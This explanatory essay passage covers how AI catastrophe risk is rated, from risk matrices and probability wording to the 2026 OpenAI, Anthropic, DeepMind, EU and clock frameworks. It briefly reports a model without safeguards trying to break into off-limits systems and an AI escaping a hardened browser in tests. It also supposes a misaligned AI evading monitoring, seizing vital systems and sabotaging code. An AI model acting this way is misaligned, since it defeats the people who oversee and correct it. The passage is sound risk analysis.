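The top level covers both a very expensive cyberattack and human extinction, so the 9% for misalignment is at best an upper bound on the experts' average probability of extinction from misalignment by 2030. An extinction forecaster could use the same method with a sixth level for existential catastrophe.

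Boundaries also affected the study's main finding, that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The researchers used 10% only as a convenient reference point and warn that small changes to the definitions of the levels could move a risk across that line. The interval for false information includes 10%. Participants in a pilot pointed out that the original threshold for catastrophic losses, $10 billion, was too low because some existing damage exceeded it, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level.

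A commenter on Slattery's forum summary (2026) asked how much the answers would change if the question covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they barely changed, AI might not have added much danger, but only become part of systems that were already dangerous. The study didn't include this question, so its risk levels don't show how much of the risk would disappear without AI.

### How a grid can misrank risks

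A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, where each cell has a level or colour. Companies and governments use these grids widely. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that they can give the same rating to very different risks, and can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

For example, suppose a matrix has a likelihood boundary at 10% and a severity boundary at a million deaths.

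| | Up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **10% or more** | yellow | red |
| **Below 10%** | green | yellow |

Risk A has an 11% chance of killing 1.1 million people, so it is rated red. Risk B has a 9% chance of killing all 8 billion people, so it is rated yellow. Expected deaths are 121,000 for A and 720 million for B, nearly 6,000 times as many, but an official who dealt with red risks first would start with A.

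The errors are worst when more severe risks tend to be less likely. Cox found that a matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. Many global risks follow this pattern, since small disasters are much more common than enormous ones.

A finer grid would reduce the problem but not remove it, because combinations of likelihood and severity with the same expected harm lie on a curve, which rectangular cells can't follow exactly. Some of the Torino scale's boundaries are diagonal, so a larger but less likely impact can get the same level as a smaller, more likely one. The red levels are an exception, since a certain collision that would destroy one area scores 8, while a 90% chance of an impact that would end civilization scores at most 7. This may be defensible for asteroids, because a certain collision requires evacuation, but it means the level doesn't measure expected harm.

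Cox also argued that risk levels are a poor guide to spending. On Turchin and Denkenberger's scale, a project that cut a risk from 11% to 9% would move it from red to orange, while one that cut a risk from 90% to 11% would leave it red. The second reduction is almost forty times as large.

### What people take from words, colours and numbers

The colours may encourage this mistake. Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023), in *Do Colored Cells in Risk Matrices Affect Decision-Making and Risk Perception?*, ran two randomized studies in which people chose between ways of reducing risks or said how much they would pay for them. They found preliminary evidence that people valued a reduction more when it moved the risk across a colour boundary. The effect was stronger, or appeared only, among people who were good with numbers, so training in statistics may not protect against it.

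Verbal labels for probabilities have long caused misunderstandings. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

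The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines its probability terms to try to prevent misreading. "Unlikely" means a probability below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from a panel report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Even volunteers who could consult the official definitions often gave answers that didn't match them. Those who saw a numerical range printed next to the term in the sentence did better.

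*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages. People everywhere tended to understand the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, for example by taking "very unlikely" to mean something more probable. Adding the numerical range to the sentence again brought their answers closer to the official meanings.

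The severity of an outcome may also affect how people interpret a probability word. *Communicating Environmental Risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) reports experiments in which people gave the same phrase a higher probability when it described a more severe event. Readers might therefore take "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability for human extinction than for a late train, although none of these experiments tested extinction.

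The climate panel's terms can also clash badly with a risk level.

| Estimate | Colour scale | Dorigo's score | Climate panel's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | orange | 10 out of 10 | exceptionally unlikely |
| 1% | orange | 10 out of 10 | very unlikely |
| 5% | orange | 10 out of 10 | very unlikely |

A newspaper could correctly report the superforecasters' 0.2% as either "exceptionally unlikely" or "the highest possible threat level", depending on the definition used. The first label describes only likelihood, while the second comes from Dorigo's score, which depends mostly on severity.

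People can misunderstand numbers too. Axios notes that people inside an AI laboratory can use 10% to mean enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while outsiders hear it as they would hear a 10% chance that their plane will crash. A range shows the uncertainty, and forecasters have some reason to think that showing it won't lose them their readers' trust. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Telling people that a figure was uncertain lowered their trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of a numerical range. The figures were about topics such as unemployment and migration, and their ranges were far narrower than those for AI risk.

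### A format for reporting an estimate

The safest way to use a risk level is to publish it alongside the information that it leaves out. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | humanity permanently loses power to AI systems that seek it in ways nobody intended |
| Date | by 2070 |
| Probability | 5%, with a range of 1% to 40% |
| Confidence | low, because the later steps rest on judgement and have no past cases |
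| Level | orange on Turchin and Denkenberger's scale, red at the top of the range |

Confidence needs its own row because it describes the quality of the evidence, which the probability doesn't show. A forecaster can have high confidence in a 50% chance that a coin lands heads, but very low confidence in a 50% chance that people stop a misaligned AI. The climate panel also reports probability and confidence separately.

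The forecaster should link the level to the scale's definitions and to the action it calls for. She should choose the scale before calculating her estimate, so that she can't pick whichever one makes the result look alarming or reassuring. She should also publish any later change in the probability, even if the level stays the same, because a fall from 9% to 1% matters a great deal but would leave the level at orange. If her range covers two levels, as Carlsmith's does, she should report both.

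## Risk levels now used for advanced AI

AI companies, governments and campaigners all publish danger levels for advanced AI, but none of them calculates the levels from a probability of extinction. Most developers rate what an AI system can do. Anthropic also rates the risk that remains after safeguards, European law sorts AI systems mainly by use, and two well-known clocks are based on a general judgement about danger. So "high" can describe a model's hacking ability or software that sorts job applications, depending on the document.

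### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's announcement of the current version, a model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

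OpenAI has changed what the levels mean. The first version of its framework, from 2023, had four levels, and OpenAI promised not to release a model that was still above "medium" after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 version allows the company to consider releasing a high-risk model once it has reduced the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival has already released a similar one.

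OpenAI first used the Critical level in 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a model it was still developing. On 1 September it decided that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
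- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. It might have learned about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI still had to judge whether these results showed an ability to attack "many" critical systems.

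OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that it was still at the Critical level. OpenAI said it released Astra because the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the attack on Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

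None of this could lower Astra's level, because OpenAI's scale rates what the underlying model can do, and safeguards don't change that. The scale helps decide how much protection a model needs, but it doesn't measure how much danger remains once that protection is in place.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July:

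- *Known chemical and biological weapons*: AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- *New chemical and biological weapons*: AI can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. The policy has in mind weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid.
- *Misalignment in high-stakes settings*: people rely so heavily on AI systems, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
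- *Automated research*: AI can replace or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-level research teams. For now Anthropic assesses this only for AI research.

Anthropic considers the last threshold met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, progress is 9-fold a year, and the doubled rate is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough by itself, since twice the input doesn't always give twice the output.

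On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on the company's overall progress. In the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it didn't think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, so a company can meet the threshold before any of its models does.

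A model can also cross a threshold while the risk stays low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

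Crossing a threshold has weaker consequences than it once did. In its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the current one, it lists what it plans to do, such as keeping and analysing logs of all critical development work. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow them alone, because the world might be less safe if careful developers paused and careless ones carried on. It does promise to delay development as necessary if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

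Companies can also take precautions that no threshold requires. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, although he had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Version 3.4 does not list either measure among its mitigations for automated research.

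### Anthropic's verbal ratings

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it rates the risk that remains after its safeguards. In principle, such a rating is closer to an extinction estimate than a capability threshold is. These are its ratings for misalignment during 2026.

| Month | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible |
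| April | Claude Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | very low |
| August | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | low |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | low |

The April rating shows why the qualifying words matter. Anthropic thought the risk had risen and that it had to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, but a reader who saw only "very low" would have noticed no change since February.

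The rated event is also several steps away from extinction. Anthropic's February report describes an AI system that misuses its access inside a powerful organization, perhaps by inserting security flaws into important code, and so raises the risk of a *later* catastrophe. The company's policy counts the destabilization of global systems as catastrophic, as well as existential threats. The rating covers only the models that exist when Anthropic writes the report. If the new models in each six-month period added a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, which many people would call low, the total over ten years would be about 9.5%.

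Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August resembles a composite model with words in place of numbers. It claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely", and that if a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 70%, the chance of such misalignment without successful prevention is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3%. If they mean 10% and 55%, which is also a fair reading, the chance is 0.1 × 0.45 = 4.5%, fifteen times as high.

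The claims aren't independent either. The report's first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight Anthropic uses to detect misbehaviour. If that claim is wrong, Anthropic is underestimating both the chance of hidden misalignment and the chance that its attempts to prevent harm will fail.

A rating of remaining risk also depends on whether the safeguards are in use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the August report's disclosure that the filters had been off for eleven months of contractors' exchanges with the company's models. An assessor rating the remaining risk would need to know this, although it would not affect a capability threshold.

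METR, an outside reviewer, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The rating may still be correct despite the inadequate support. Also in February, Anthropic wrote in its policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026) that ruling out that a model had reached its then-current threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

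The log also records repeated changes to the thresholds. Anthropic issued versions 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months. One update clarified what "doubling" meant, and another revised the threshold for new weapons. Ratings from different months may therefore use different definitions, so it helps to check these before comparing the ratings.

### Google DeepMind and the Shanghai framework

Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. In the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, these levels cover areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company tests models against an alert threshold set below the critical level, which leaves time to prepare. A model can trigger an alert without reaching a critical level, so news reports should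 distinguish between the two.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with three risk zones. Developers can deploy a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone they need stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses the model, and in the red zone they should suspend its development or deployment. The boundaries are "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark dangers the framework treats as unacceptable.

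The Shanghai framework considers more of a model's context than the other developers' thresholds do. Assessors consider where people will deploy the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make that harm possible. Two identical models could in principle be in different zones if one ran on an isolated computer and the other had access to a power grid. But the red zone doesn't correspond to any particular probability of extinction, and it has no connection with Turchin and Denkenberger's red level, which begins at 10%.

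### Government categories

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It treats uses such as sorting job applications or assessing credit as high-risk, and requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight for them. Chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, and most other systems have no special obligations.

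Lawmakers designed these categories to protect people's health, safety and rights, so they are a poor guide to extinction risk. A simple program that ranks job applicants can count as high-risk even though it has practically no chance of causing human extinction. A much more powerful system might not count as high-risk if nobody uses it for a listed purpose.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are more relevant here. A model falls in this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate others. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, which include loss of control under the EU's code of practice. The number of calculations is easy to check but only a rough proxy for capability, since better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing.

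The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, summarizes the evidence for more than thirty governments but has no risk levels. It says that AI systems showed early signs of abilities that could contribute to a loss of control, but not at a level that would enable it, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. The report gives no probability of extinction. That suits a document that has to represent many experts fairly, but a government that wants to compare a rule's cost with its benefit will have to get a number elsewhere.

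### The two clocks

The Doomsday Clock is the older and better known of the two. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists started it in 1947, and in January 2026 set it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board decides the time after consulting sponsors who include Nobel laureates. The board considers nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies such as AI. It publishes its reasons but no formula, so nobody can work out how much AI contributed to the setting.

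IMD, a Swiss business school, launched its AI Safety Clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight and had moved it to 20 minutes by September 2025. Midnight represents general AI that people can't control. IMD's researchers track the sophistication of AI systems, their autonomy and their ability to affect the physical world, along with progress in regulation. They use many websites and news feeds, and expert judgement. They have publicly described these inputs, but not a rule for converting them into minutes.

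Each clock shows only which way its owners think the danger is moving. A minute on either clock doesn't stand for any amount of time or probability. The AI clock moved nine minutes closer to midnight in a year and would reach it around the end of 2027 at that rate, but that date isn't a forecast. Similarly, the 20 minutes left on the AI clock and the 85 seconds left on the other don't mean that AI is fourteen times less dangerous than all threats together.

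### What each level measures

| System | What it rates | Who decides | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High and Critical | capability | OpenAI's leadership, with an internal advisory group | tests and expert assessment | safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too |
| Anthropic's thresholds | capability, reliance on AI and pace of research | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | tests, internal data and forecasts | planned safeguards and more reporting |
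| Anthropic's verbal ratings | residual risk | the same two people | tests, monitoring and written argument | a decision on whether the benefits justify the risk |
| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | capability | Google DeepMind's internal safety bodies | early-warning tests | stronger security and limits on deployment |
| Shanghai framework's zones | capability in its setting | developers or assessors who apply it | tests and analysis of threats | routine use, restricted use or suspension |
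| EU AI Act's categories | legal use; for the largest models, systemic risk | lawmakers and regulators | intended use; computing power and capability | bans or legal duties |
| International AI Safety Report | no level; strength of evidence | its expert authors | published research | nothing binding |
| AI Safety Clock | overall danger from AI | IMD's researchers | news, technical trends and judgement | publicity |
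| Doomsday Clock | overall danger from several causes | the Bulletin's board | expert judgement | publicity |

Only the EU's categories have the force of law. In the developers' systems, the company that profits from a model also decides its risk level. However, Anthropic needs approval from its board and an independent trust if an important part of its case for going ahead is that competitors' models create the same dangers anyway.

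### From a Critical rating to extinction

In a composite model, a capability threshold covers only whether an AI system can do a particular dangerous thing. Astra's Critical level for cybersecurity illustrates what else a forecaster would need. OpenAI distinguishes harm caused by malicious users from harm caused by a misaligned model acting on its own. The table uses invented probabilities to follow the malicious-user route over ten years.

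| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| AI can attack many well-protected systems | 100% | 100% |
| Someone tries to use it for mass destruction | 50% | 50% |
| They get past the safeguards | 40% | 20% |
| The attack causes severe harm | 25% | 5% |
| The damage becomes a worldwide catastrophe | 4% | 0.2% |
| Nobody survives | 1% | 0.002% |

The Critical rating is evidence for the first row only. OpenAI's tests of its safeguards are somewhat relevant to the third, but a refusal rate of 91.5% doesn't mean the safeguards have a 91.5% chance of stopping an attacker. If each attempt to trick the model had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring, which should lower that chance. It would be higher for attackers who learn from their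 failures.

The fourth row depends on defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. OpenAI plans to give some defenders wider access to Astra's cyber abilities for this purpose. The last two rows are about how societies fail and recover, so no test of hacking ability can settle them. Even an attack that met OpenAI's definition of severe harm could leave almost everyone alive.

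For the second route, suppose there is a 5% chance that a misaligned model tries to take control, a 40% chance that it gets past monitoring, a 25% chance that it then seizes vital systems, a 40% chance that people can't take them back, and a 20% chance that everyone dies as a result. Multiplying these gives a 0.04% chance of extinction. Both routes start from the same Critical rating, but in this example the second is ten times less likely to begin and twenty times more likely to end in extinction. It is more likely to end that way because an AI that has already defeated people's attempts to stop it could keep going.

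People's choices affect nearly every row after the first. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. A forecaster who agrees can still give a number if she states which policies she expects. If better safeguards halved the 40% in both routes, her total would fall from 0.042% to 0.021%, but the model would stay at Critical.

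She can also work out how much the announcement of a Critical rating should change her estimate. Suppose that before September 2026 she had given the first row a 60% chance. Her total for the two routes would have been about 0.025%, and raising the first row to 100% brings it to 0.042%. The announcement therefore raises her estimate by about two-thirds, unless it also changes the chances she gives the later steps.
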